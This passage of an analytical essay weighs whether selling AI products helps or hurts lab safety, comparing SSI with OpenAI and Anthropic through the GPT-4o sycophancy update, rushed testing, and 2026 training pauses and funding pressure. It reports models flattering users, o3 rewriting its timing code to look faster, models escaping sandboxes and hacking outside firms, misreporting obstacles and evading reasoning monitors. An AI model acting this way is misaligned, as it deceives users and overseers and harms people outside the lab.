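*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* bases the economic argument on ordinary products. Buyers who know that a product is unsafe pay less for it or buy from another company. A company that expects to deal with the same customers and regulators for years also has a reputation to protect. Business customers can be especially demanding, because a faulty system may interrupt their work or expose their data.

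Suppose a bank would pay $10 million a year for an AI system that never made serious mistakes. A careless version's errors would cost the bank $3 million a year and other people $5 million. If the bank could tell the two versions apart, it would pay at most $7 million for the careless one, so the developer could gain up to $3 million a year by making the system safe. Preventing the errors would save $8 million in total, so the developer would receive less than half of the benefit. If the bank couldn't tell the versions apart, the developer would gain nothing by making the system safe.

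Askell, Brundage and Hadfield expected that buyers of AI would struggle to judge how risky a system is, and that some of the harm would fall on outsiders. Waiting to see which systems fail leaves everyone exposed in the meantime, and doesn't help if the first failure is catastrophic. Developers may not know how risky their systems are either. The three compared the risk to outsiders with that from more than 8,000 Volkswagen vehicles recalled in 2018 for a possible brake fault, which could have injured pedestrians as well as drivers.

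"The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development" (2019) asks why drug companies, which also gain from reaching the market early, don't compete by skipping safety work. Its answer is that regulation, liability and the market together set a minimum safety standard in established industries. AI had little regulation of its own at the time.

Liability does not depend on sales, so a lab without products could presumably be sued if its model escaped from a test. California's suit over the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI's AI agents carried out from a test environment, alleges that the company failed to contain experimental systems, according to TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe*. OpenAI disputes this. California's attorney general counted 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with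 four firms*. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that the company had moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work around August, months before California sued. The incident and the reaction to it were apparently enough to make OpenAI put more resources into security, though it is hard to say how much fear of losing customers contributed.

The 2019 argument is least reassuring about a sudden leap in AI. A developer whose system put it years ahead of everyone else could profit from that lead whether or not customers were satisfied, and a court could do little after a catastrophe. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield concluded that markets and liability might then do little for safety, and that checks before release, such as industry rules or international oversight, might work better. SSI originally planned to make just such a leap. The 2019 argument counts against that plan,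 because customers would have had no influence on the system before it was finished and might have had very little afterwards.

### The flattering GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that caused the model to flatter users, endorse their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update four days later and explained the failure in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). In AI, sycophancy is a model's tendency to please its user at the expense of honesty or good advice.

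OpenAI trains its models partly by having them write answers, scoring the answers and making the high-scoring kinds more likely. The score combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

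To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the main signal gives a frank answer 8 points and a flattering one 5, while users give the frank answer 5 and the flattering one 9. If the main signal counts for 80 per cent of the total, the frank answer wins by 7.4 to 5.8. If it counts for only half, the flattering answer wins by 7 to 6.5, even though nobody at the company decided to reward flattery.

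The update did well in OpenAI's usual checks. None of the tests the company used to approve releases measured flattery, though some of its researchers were studying related problems. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert staff who talked to the model before launch said it felt slightly off. OpenAI chose to rely on the good results over their impressions, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

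Complaints followed once everyone had the update. According to a Bloomberg report cited in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, one user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and ChatGPT supplied them. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see the model was misbehaving, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it started to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

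OpenAI then added tests for flattery to its approval process. It promised to block a launch over problems such as deception or a bad personality even when the measurements looked good, and to take its testers' impressions more seriously. It also planned to try some updates on volunteers first, and to announce even small changes along with their known limitations. The software developer Simon Willison, who had called the company's first explanation "relatively thin", welcomed the longer one (Willison, 2025).

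In about three days, the public exposed a fault that OpenAI's tests and small trial had missed. OpenAI also learned that many users had begun asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had not seen nearly as much a year earlier. A lab with no users could not have learned this from its own model.

But SSI's defenders can cite the case too. Users' thumbs-up ratings helped cause the fault, and users' approval in the trial then persuaded OpenAI to overrule its own testers. The company admitted in its first explanation that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, a 2025 post on its community forum). A lab without customers might have had similar trouble with paid raters, but it would not have had users' approval to weigh against its testers' doubts. It is less clear that a product deadline was to blame, since OpenAI did not mention one and said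 it went ahead because users had responded well.

### Whether the lessons last

Ordinary people can recognise flattery, but they would be much worse at spotting a subtle error in a drug design by a system that knows more chemistry than any chemist. OpenAI accepts that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, thought the company's 2025 statement was strong given its assumptions, but strongly disagreed with several of them.

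OpenAI's experience with earlier models did not prepare its safeguards for its long-running model. The earlier models generally stopped when they hit a restriction, but the new one often kept looking for a way round it. Staff discovered this by using the new model, so the example supports gradual release, but it also supports doubts about how far ahead gradual release lets labs anticipate problems.

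How well lessons from one model apply to later ones seems to depend mostly on how much stronger each new model is. Many lessons will still apply for a generation or two if the gains are small, but few may if a model is far stronger than the last. This weakens OpenAI's case but does little to support SSI's, because a lab that goes straight to superintelligence has even less experience to draw on. Sutskever himself has since moved towards gradual release.

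### Mistakes that nobody can take back

OpenAI could withdraw the GPT-4o update because the model ran on computers it controlled. It could not have done so if it had published the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, since other people would have kept copies. And if a model has already helped someone build a weapon, withdrawing it does not undo the harm.

In an October 2026 interview with a Politico podcast, which the Greek site Dnews reported, Altman said the world should accept some bad effects of AI in return for its benefits, but not truly catastrophic risks such as a serious loss of control. That distinction is reasonable, but to apply it a company must know before release which kind of harm a new model could do. The GPT-4o tests missed a fairly obvious fault, so it is hard to be confident that tests for much rarer and worse faults would do better.

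OpenAI said in 2025 that it might keep some future models in closed settings, limit them to trusted users, or release tools that the AI had developed instead of the AI itself. Its policy for the most dangerous systems is therefore quite close to SSI's, and the main difference is that OpenAI can sell weaker models while it holds back the stronger ones.

### ChatGPT and the race

A release can also make rivals hurry. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, about ten weeks after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. OpenAI has called that launch a "Rorschach test" for the field, because people who expected a sudden jump in AI saw it as bad for safety and those who expected steady progress saw it as a chance to learn.

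Askell, Brundage and Hadfield had described the danger three years before. If coming first brings the largest reward, a company can improve its chances by spending less on safety and moving faster. This lowers its rivals' chances, so they cut their safety work too. They all end up with about the same chance of winning as before, but their systems are riskier. A price war works similarly but mostly benefits customers, whereas safety cuts can hurt people who never bought anything. The three also noted that companies that enter a market late often do better than the first one, and in that case there is less reason to rush.

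Altman now worries about the race too. In November 2026 he said that "the race dynamic in the fog of war" was a bad thing, meaning that AI companies know little about what their competitors are doing. According to IT之家's *奥尔特曼称 OpenAI 没法让所有人满意，必须平衡 AI 安全与发展*, he warned that such a race could leave safety short of investment and called for common standards. But OpenAI does not want competition to end. Its *People must remain in control of the future*, published later that month, says competition drives progress, gives people a choice and helps prevent a concentration of power.

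ChatGPT probably sped up the race, though several companies were already building language models and would have released chatbots eventually. Another product would not necessarily have the same effect. If SSI began selling an ordinary chatbot now, its rivals would have little reason to change their plans, unless the chatbot showed them that, in Sutskever's words, "something different is possible".

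## Have products crowded out safety work at the labs that sell them?

Giving up products is a big advantage for SSI only if products do real damage to safety work at other labs. The best-documented allegations of such damage all concern OpenAI, which is said to have broken a promise of computing power and rushed two sets of tests. In 2026, however, both OpenAI and Anthropic held back models or stopped training for safety reasons while customers were waiting.

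### The computing power promised to superalignment

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team under Sutskever and Leike to work out how to control AI much smarter than people, a problem the company called superalignment. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI set a goal of solving it within four years and promised the effort 20 per cent of the compute it had already secured.

Less than a year later, OpenAI disbanded the team, which had about 25 members left. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cited six people familiar with the team's work, who said it had never received anything close to 20 per cent. The team got a much smaller share of a budget that OpenAI revised every quarter, and managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips between revisions. Murati, then chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. According to Tech Brew,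 The New Yorker later put the team's share at 1 to 2 per cent, on the oldest hardware.

OpenAI did not respond to Kahn. When Leike resigned, Altman and Brockman publicly thanked him and wrote that OpenAI had to "keep elevating our safety work". They emphasized testing the models then under development much more than theories about how to make future ones safe. They may simply have thought that the superalignment team's research deserved fewer chips than Leike thought it did.

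How badly OpenAI broke its promise depends on how the 20 per cent was meant to be calculated. One of Kahn's sources said nobody had told the team, and gave three possible readings. The table applies each reading to an imaginary company whose compute in July 2023 could do 100 units of work a year.

| Reading of the promise | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
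| 5% every year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Mostly in the last year | 2 | 2 | 2 | 14 | 20 |

On the last reading, a team that got 1 or 2 per cent in its first year was roughly on schedule. But OpenAI disbanded the team before that year was over, so it could never have received the large final share. The company had also written that it expected "many teams to contribute", which would have let it count compute that other teams used. A safety team can do very little to hold its managers to a promise this loose.

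It is also unclear how much products were to blame. Leike blamed them in part. Besides his remark about "shiny products", he wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled for compute. But Goldman (2024) reported that he ended by telling OpenAI's staff he believed they could change its culture, so he apparently didn't think a company had to stop selling products to be safe.

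Epoch AI estimates that serving customers took only about a quarter of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024. The company could therefore probably have kept its promise without turning away any customers. The team seems to have lost out on compute mainly to other researchers, many of whom were presumably working on the next model to sell. SSI has no customers, but its safety work could similarly lose out to researchers who want chips to make its AI more capable.

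Office politics also contributed to the shortage. Five of Kahn's sources said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman and then stopped coming to work, though another said it had been there from the start. Without Sutskever, the team had nobody with enough standing to argue for its share. SSI presumably doesn't have that problem because Sutskever runs it, but that advantage would remain if SSI started selling a chatbot.

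### A launch date for GPT-4o

The first release of GPT-4o, in May 2024, offers better evidence that a product deadline rushed safety tests. It came almost a year before the flattering update. OpenAI had recently adopted its Preparedness Framework, a set of rules for testing models for catastrophic risks, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. GPT-4o was the company's first big chance to apply them.

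Three people told the Washington Post, in a report carried by the Sun Journal, that some of OpenAI's safety staff felt pressured to speed through tests to meet a launch date set by the company's leaders. The testers squeezed the tests into one week. OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the testing began. "We basically failed at the process," one of the three said.

OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though the launch had been stressful. A member of the preparedness team said a week had been enough for the tests, but acknowledged that the timing had been "squeezed". His team had rehearsed and had lined up human evaluators in several cities. It had also warned the company's safety advisers that they would have little time to study the results. In April, OpenAI's leaders had agreed that if the tests found anything alarming,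 the company would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.

The plan to fall back on a different model was sensible, because a bad result would not have forced OpenAI to choose between releasing a dangerous model and missing the launch. It also suggests that the leaders were firmly set on the date, since they apparently had no plan for a later launch.

None of the sources alleged that the rush led OpenAI to release a dangerous model, and staff had expected GPT-4o to pass. But the tests are meant to catch dangers that staff don't expect, and hurried testers are more likely to miss them. William Saunders, a research engineer who had left OpenAI that February, described a wider pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet shipping dates. OpenAI promised to allow more time in future.

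This is the case that helps SSI most, because its testers have no launch date to meet.

### From months to days

Eleven months later the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving testers less time. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* relays the main claims. Testers had spent six months on GPT-4, released in 2023, but had only days for o3, a newer, more powerful model. People involved said that the tests had become less thorough and that OpenAI wanted to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI. One of them, whom Windows Central also quotes, said the company wanted to release the model faster "because there is more demand for it" and called this "reckless".

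Not every tester had only days. METR, a research institute that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had three weeks with o3 before its release, according to a later article in The Decoder. METR found that the model tried to cheat in roughly 1 to 2 per cent of test cases. In one case, o3 replaced the code that timed its work so that it appeared to finish much faster than it had.

A more worrying complaint was that OpenAI had apparently not run some tests at all. It had committed to giving models extra training on specialised material, such as biology, to find out how much they could help a determined attacker. The Financial Times reported that it had done this only with older, weaker models. The safety report for o3-mini, a smaller relative of o3, included such a result for GPT-4o but none for newer models. A former employee also criticised OpenAI for testing unfinished versions of models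 instead of the ones it released.

OpenAI answered that those versions were nearly identical to the finished models, that automation had made its tests more efficient, and that no agreed standard required the extra training. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems at the time, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Automation may well explain why some tests took less time, but not why OpenAI left others out.

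The sources blamed both customers and rivals for the hurry. SSI has no customers, but it does have rivals.

### Who speaks to reporters

The allegations against OpenAI come mostly from people who were unhappy enough to resign or talk to a journalist. Fortune (2024) named eight researchers, including the co-founder John Schulman, who had left in addition to Sutskever and Leike. That is a lot of people for a small field, but researchers also leave for money, more interesting work or personal disputes. Employees who thought the tests were fine had little reason to contact a reporter, so reporters were more likely to hear about a rushed launch than one where testers had all the time they wanted.

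However, OpenAI required departing staff to sign an agreement that let the company take back their shares if they criticised it. Altman said that OpenAI had never used this power and would change the paperwork. Even so, Kahn's sources stayed anonymous because they feared losing their jobs, their shares or both, and others with similar complaints may have said nothing.

The same few accounts also tend to recur. In 2025 two nonprofit watchdogs published "The OpenAI Files", which Fortune (2025) described as drawing on legal documents, media coverage and insiders' accounts. The collection is useful, but treating it as independent confirmation of the earlier reports risks counting some people's accounts twice.

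A bigger problem is that all three cases come from OpenAI, so researchers can't use them to separate the effect of having products from the effect of the company's managers. They would need to compare the test schedules and compute budgets of several similar labs, some with products and some without. No lab without products has opened such records to outsiders, so nobody outside SSI, for example, knows what share of its compute goes to its safety researchers.

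### The delays of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic stopped several times in 2026, which suggests that products do not always come first, even at the companies with the most customers.

In August, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks and moved resources to safety. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that an unreleased model had escaped from its sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep it from reaching other computers. In September, another research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI again suspended training of its most capable models.

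That second pause lasted 11 days, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents, which can carry out long tasks on their own, try to break out of its closed environments. The agents escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws they had found, cut off the models' internet access and resumed training on 1 October.

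Eleven days is a short time to secure systems with that many flaws. Three weeks after training resumed, METR and another safety organisation, Redwood Research, published weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from the company's monitors. OpenAI said it had since patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not checked the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

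OpenAI kept selling its existing models while it fixed the new ones. SSI's founders did not mention this advantage of having products. If SSI stopped its research for a month, it would have no revenue from another business, and its runway would be a month shorter.

At the end of September OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a new version of its most powerful model. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quoted the company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent at finishing tasks, but OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), the company was unhappy with how well the model kept to what users had authorised and how it told them what it had done.

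Its replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November, 50 days after OpenAI announced the delay and two days before Anthropic's stock market debut. The timing suggests competitive pressure, though it doesn't prove that OpenAI hurried. According to the system card, OpenAI's safety report on the model, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model did about as well as the original GPT-6 Astra on most tests of alignment, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. That is very close to one of the faults for which OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1. Because the comparison is with GPT-6, the new model may still be better than the shelved one, but the extra seven weeks don't seem to have solved the problem.

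GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of detecting when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Mowshowitz expects tests to become more misleading and the challenge to get harder, so he thinks a company whose scores merely hold steady is falling behind.

OpenAI gave up something customers wanted when it tightened the limits on what its new Astra model will do for users. In an internal test on recently disclosed browser flaws, the model ran code of its own choosing in 53.5 per cent of attempts, up from 31.5 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI accepted that the tighter limits make the new model less useful than GPT-6 Astra even for permitted security work, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026).

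Anthropic announced in August 2026 that it had halted external evaluations of its models' hacking abilities and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. Such evaluations are safety work, so the company made an accident less likely but also learned less about what its models could do.

Anthropic announced its larger delay on 30 November. It moved the early training of its next model from November to January, and it separately put off the general release of some advanced models, as Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* explains. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) treats these two decisions as a single postponement. The training delay will last six weeks, or longer if Amodei isn't satisfied by January. The releases have no fixed date and must wait until Anthropic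 is better at detecting and preventing misuse, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*. Smaller research projects continue. Anthropic is also moving well over 100 people to security, alignment and monitoring, including some from the teams that train its models.

Amodei called the delays costly and said no incident had forced the six-week one. That makes Anthropic's decision better evidence than OpenAI's pauses, because a company that stops after a break-in may mostly be trying to limit the damage. The announcement came 11 days after a share sale that raised $81 billion. The buyers could no longer withhold their money, but they could sell their shares. The company's value had already fallen from $2 trillion on its first day of trading to about $1.3 trillion.

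These delays make it hard to argue that products always crowd out safety, but products may still shorten the delays. Anthropic, which had dropped an earlier pledge to pause if its safeguards fell short, might have waited six months instead of six weeks if it had no customers. But Amodei's reasons for not stopping development entirely have little to do with customers. He wrote that a halt to AI development would be "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. SSI could give the same reason.

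### Accidents before release

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, which led to much of this caution, began in an internal OpenAI test, not with a product or a customer's request. OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking abilities when they got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems.

KTVU's timeline of the year's incidents includes similar accidents at three other companies, in which AI models broke into outside organisations during tests. Anthropic went through 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations. Google disclosed that Gemini had broken into three companies, and Meta blamed a misconfigured test for an intrusion by its Muse model. These incidents show that a model can do serious harm outside the company that built it, even if the company has not released it. They don't show that customers' use is safe, since Anthropic, at least,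 found its cases by searching test records.

Selling nothing would not remove this danger for SSI, because it still has to find out what its models can do, and careful testing means more runs in which something can go wrong. Anthropic's count works out to one victim per 47,000 runs. At that rate, a lab that ran 5,000 tests would have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one break-in. The true rate must depend heavily on how strong the model is and how well the lab contains it. A small lab could lower the risk by testing less, but it would then know less about what its models can do.

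SSI's defenders could reply that commercial demand helped cause the accidents. Customers pay for agents that keep going when they hit an obstacle, and persistence was part of the trouble with GPT-6.1 Astra. A company in a hurry may also contain its tests less securely. Both points are plausible, but a lab that hopes AI will solve hard research problems also needs persistent AI, and SSI's founders planned to move quickly too.

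The attack is just as much a problem for the view that selling products makes AI safer. ChatGPT's users could not have found the fault, because they didn't have the model. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion itself, about a week before OpenAI announced that its AI was responsible. Rules that apply at release would also have come too late. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does call for protections when staff heavily use a powerful model inside the company, but Fortune (2026) reported that some experts doubted OpenAI had put them in place properly.

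Those protections matter more as models get stronger. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI gave that model its highest rating for hacking ability, Critical. With the right tools and access, a model at that level can find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. It is dangerous on its maker's own computers even if nobody buys access to it.

Amodei has since called for laws that would cover models used only inside AI companies. He also wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one, and Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait. A law covering internal use could apply to SSI now, rather than only once it releases a product.

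## How fundraising puts pressure on a lab with no revenue

A lab with no revenue pays for every pause with its investors' money, so how long it can afford to be careful depends on how much of that money is left and when it must raise more.

### Why investors pay in stages

Venture investors rarely give a young company all the money its plan requires. They buy enough new shares to fund it for the next year or two, and both sides have some idea of what the company should achieve by then. An AI lab might have to show that its training method works on a small model. Sometimes the contract makes this a formal milestone, and the investors hold back an instalment until the company reaches it. Otherwise the company has to raise more money before it runs out, and it will get a poor price for its shares if it has nothing to show.

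Suppose a lab needs $1 billion and has a 20 per cent chance of producing technology worth $4 billion to its investors. On average they would get back $800 million, so they would refuse to fund the whole plan at once. But if the first $200 million is enough to find out whether the idea works, they can pay that and add the other $800 million only if it does. They then have an 80 per cent chance of losing $200 million and a 20 per cent chance of making $3 billion, which gives an average profit of $440 million.

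Staging therefore lets investors fund labs that would otherwise look like bad investments, and some neolabs probably wouldn't exist without it. But the lab in the example has an 80 per cent chance of closing after its first check, so its staff have a strong incentive to make the early result look good and to have it ready on time.

Gompers (1995), in *Optimal Investment, Monitoring, and the Staging of Venture Capital*, used a random sample of 794 venture-backed companies to study agency costs, the losses that arise when managers use other people's money for their own ends. For example, a founder who loves a research problem may want to keep working on it long after it has stopped looking profitable. Gompers expected these costs to be highest where a company has little that investors could sell if it failed, and where most of its value lies in future growth. Consistent with this, investors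 checked on companies more often in industries with fewer tangible assets, more research spending and higher market values relative to the book value of their assets.

A lab without products owns little besides ideas and spends nearly everything on research, so by Gompers' reasoning its investors should monitor it very closely and fund it for only a short time at a stretch. SSI's investors apparently haven't done this. Its known funding rounds came in September 2024, April 2025 and July 2026, so the last gap was 15 months, and the 2025 investors saw little of its research. Probably few founders in Gompers' sample, which dates from before 1995, had as wide a choice of investors as Sutskever. The usual pattern is probably a better guide to how investors treat less famous labs, or would treat SSI if its reputation faded.

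Paying in stages also has a drawback. Roth, a finance researcher at Stanford, describes a trade-off between the efficiency of having all the money up front and the value of waiting to learn more. An AI lab that can commit to renting chips for three years should get a better price than one that can commit to only one year. Waiting is also less useful when early results are hard to interpret, as they often are in AI, because a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one.

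### The price of the next round

Founders can also gain from raising money in stages if things go well. Flapping Airplanes raised $180 million at a $1.5 billion valuation in January 2026 and another $1 billion at a $6 billion valuation nine months later, according to Bloomberg figures cited in *A San Francisco AI lab with a couple dozen staff* (Rojas, 2026). If both valuations include the new money, the investors in those two rounds now own about 27 per cent of the lab. If they had invested the whole sum at January's price, they would own about 47 per cent.

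A falling share price hurts staff as well as founders, because start-ups pay people partly in shares or in options, which are rights to buy shares later at a fixed price. For example, a lab might have 100 million shares that last sold for $100 each and need another $2 billion. One of its engineers has options to buy 10,000 shares at $100.

| Price in the next round | Value of existing shares | New shares the lab must sell | Part of the lab that existing owners keep | Engineer's gain on paper |
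|---|---|---|---|---|
| $150 | $15 billion | 13.3 million | 88% | $500,000 |
| $100 | $10 billion | 20 million | 83% | $0 |
| $60 | $6 billion | 33.3 million | 75% | $0 |

At $60 the engineer's options are worthless unless the price later rises by more than two-thirds. Earlier investors often have a right to extra shares when a later round sells shares at a lower price, which further reduces the percentage of the lab that staff own. If the lab is sold, investors usually get their money back before staff get anything. SSI's terms are not public, but if all its investors have the right to be repaid first and have put in $8 billion, staff would get nothing for their shares in a $7 billion sale.

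Researchers whose shares have lost value may leave for other companies. *AI Is Going Back to the Lab* describes pay packages of more than $100 million at the largest technology companies and well-known researchers leaving new labs to return to them, which has rattled investors. In 2025, SSI lost Gross, who had run its fundraising, to Meta (SiliconANGLE, *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform*, 2026). When a lab owns little besides the work of its staff, such departures lower its share price further. The founder and any employees with shares therefore have a strong reason to produce something impressive before the next funding round.

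A lab may impress investors with things that have little to do with good research. In September 2026, a launch video for Jev, an AI model that gives concise alternatives to wordy text, drew 36 million views on X. Within a month, investors were offering to fund its developer, TypeSafe AI, at a valuation of $7.5 billion, though the company had no revenue. That was 40 times its earlier valuation, according to Newcomer. The video was not the only cause, because the founder's years at OpenAI and Google had already attracted attention. But a competitor, Subquadratic, soon made its own video and offered to pay at least one investor with a large following to show it.

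TypeSafe AI has a model to show people, so it is not much like SSI. Still, for any lab that needs money from investors who can't judge its research, a good demonstration may do more to raise funds than a month of safety tests. The demonstration also has to be scheduled, so the staff would be preparing for something like a product launch.

### Booms and what follows them

When investors fund a company in stages, it can do everything it promised and still fail because they have become too wary to pay the next instalment. strategy+business, summarising *Financing Risk and Bubbles of Innovation*, a 2010 paper by the economists Ramana Nanda and Matthew Rhodes-Kropf, describes this as a risk that finance theory had overlooked. Investors who fear this won't fund the first stage. In a boom, investors expect others to keep paying, so they are willing to fund it.

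In *Investment cycles and startup innovation*, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2013) followed American companies that received their first venture money between 1985 and 2004 until they went public, were acquired or went bankrupt (Rhodes-Kropf 2015, lecture slides). They reported that companies first funded in a boom were more likely to go bankrupt, but those that went public had higher valuations on their first day of trading, more patents, and more citations to those patents.

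Two economists concluded that plentiful money makes investors more willing to try risky, original ideas, a shift that was particularly clear among the most experienced investors. The successful companies funded in these periods were better than those from quieter years, which would not be expected if investors had merely become careless. *Investment Cycles and Startup Innovation* (2011), a summary of the work on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, suggests that investment cycles may create cycles of innovation.

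Neolabs look like a product of such a boom. In autumn 2025 Ben Spector, a doctoral student at Stanford, pitched Flapping Airplanes to investors without a traditional slide deck, a near-term plan to make money or an idea for a hit product. Venture firms were eager to invest, according to a press article reposted by The Lowdown Blog (2026). The boom was still going at the end of 2026, when Discovery Loop, a new company co-founded by Google's former chief scientist Jeff Dean, closed a first round of $1.2 billion (UA.News, *Startup co-founded by Google’s former chief scientist raises $1.2 billion*).

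A funding boom partly supports SSI's argument and partly weakens it. It pays for research that nervous investors would refuse to fund, perhaps including unusual approaches to alignment. But it also creates many companies that will run short of money later, and nobody knows how well they will look after safety then. The researchers behind the neolabs seem to know that money may not stay this easy to raise, which gives them a reason to raise as much as possible now.

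The twelve labs in GeekWire's *Etzioni on AI* have a combined valuation of about $127 billion, roughly four times what they have raised, so much of that value depends on investors' confidence. When investors become more cautious, the companies with the least to show for their huge valuations suffer most, according to Minval, an Azerbaijani news site relaying the Financial Times. These companies have little prospect of turning to the stock market instead, since only 243 of the 6,883 companies with a main listing in the United States expect no revenue in the coming year, and most of those are in biotechnology or mining.

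Thinking Machines' revenue was running at more than $100 million a year by September 2026, according to a source Rojas cites second-hand. That is about a twentieth of the $2 billion the company first raised, so it can't pay for much research. The revenue may be mainly useful as evidence for investors, who can see whether customers want the product without having to understand the science, whereas SSI has only its science to show them.

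### Nvidia's investment in SSI

On 27 July 2026 Nvidia and SSI announced a long-term partnership. The announcement mentions a "substantial investment" but no sum (NVIDIA, 2026). SSI would increase its compute tenfold using Nvidia's newest systems, Vera Rubin, and the two companies would work together on Nvidia's future designs.

The $5 billion figure comes from unnamed people. Bloomberg published it first, and one person briefed on the deal confirmed it to Reuters (Seetharaman, 2026, *Nvidia to invest $5 billion in Ilya Sutskever’s AI startup, source says*). Two people told Seetharaman that the companies had put the deal together within weeks, which does not suggest that SSI had to search long for a willing investor.

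Outlets disagree about how much SSI has raised. Its earlier rounds of $1 billion and $2 billion plus Nvidia's $5 billion make $8 billion, the figure Singh takes from The Economist. SiliconANGLE, using data from the research firm PitchBook, gives more than $7 billion, and Globes gives $7 billion. Both outlets may have left out the first round, but neither published a breakdown. The Decoder's *Nvidia invests in Ilya Sutskever's AI lab* puts the money from SSI's venture investors at only about $2 billion. Rojas attributes the whole $8 billion to Nvidia, probably by misreading The Economist's total.

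Minval cites PitchBook data showing that SSI is raising another $5 billion. This is most likely Nvidia's money described differently, but if it is a separate round, SSI's total could reach $13 billion. For now, $8 billion seems the best figure, though more than half of it rests on anonymous sources.

The terms of Nvidia's investment would be a better guide to the pressure on SSI than the total, but neither company has disclosed the share price, whether Nvidia paid all at once, or what rights it received. The $32 billion valuation that the press still quotes dates from 2025. If Nvidia paid $5 billion on top of that valuation, it owns about 13.5 per cent of SSI, or about 7 per cent if SSI's price had doubled in the meantime. Neither stake would give Nvidia control, but SSI would find an investor of that size hard to ignore.

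In September 2025, Nvidia signed a letter of intent to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI "progressively as each gigawatt is deployed" (NVIDIA, 2025). OpenAI was to build data centres with a power supply of at least ten gigawatts. The plan came to about $10 billion per gigawatt, and OpenAI would have received the money sooner by building faster. There is no public evidence that SSI accepted a similar condition. If it did, it would be rewarded for buying computers quickly, whether or not it had a product and however well it tested its models.

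Unlike a venture fund, Nvidia also sells processors, and SSI will probably repay the investment by buying them, according to Globes. If SSI spent the full $5 billion on processors and half the price was profit, Nvidia would recover $2.5 billion and keep its shares, even if SSI's research failed. Nvidia can therefore be more patient about a product than a fund that earns nothing until SSI's value rises. But it also has a reason to want SSI to expand, because a larger SSI would buy more processors. The deal also took business from Google, whose chips SSI had mainly relied on until then, according to a Wall Street Journal report that The Decoder cites.

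Levy and Sutskever evidently wanted the bigger computer, so an investor did not impose the expansion on SSI. Dina reports that Levy celebrated the deal by writing that deep learning happens when "a small, cracked team operates a big computer".

### A report of impatient investors

A month after the Nvidia deal, Globes wrote that some of SSI's investors were estimated to be pressing Sutskever to show progress towards launching a product. It listed backers including Nvidia, Alphabet, Sequoia and Greenoaks, but did not say which investors were pressing him or who had made the estimate.

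If true, this would be direct evidence of funding pressure at a lab with no products, and it would cast doubt on the founders' claim that their investors were "all aligned" with the mission. The timing is plausible, since Gross had wanted investors to support a couple of years of research, and that period had ended by August 2026.

But an unsourced estimate is weak evidence. The same article relayed an investor's claim that SSI would launch a model within days, and two months later Rojas still described SSI as having released no product or public research. Investors may also have asked for news without threatening anything, and SSI could have told them to wait because Nvidia had just promised it billions of dollars. Pressure to launch a product also isn't always pressure to skip safety tests, since a small, well-tested research tool might have satisfied the investors.

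### How long $5 billion lasts

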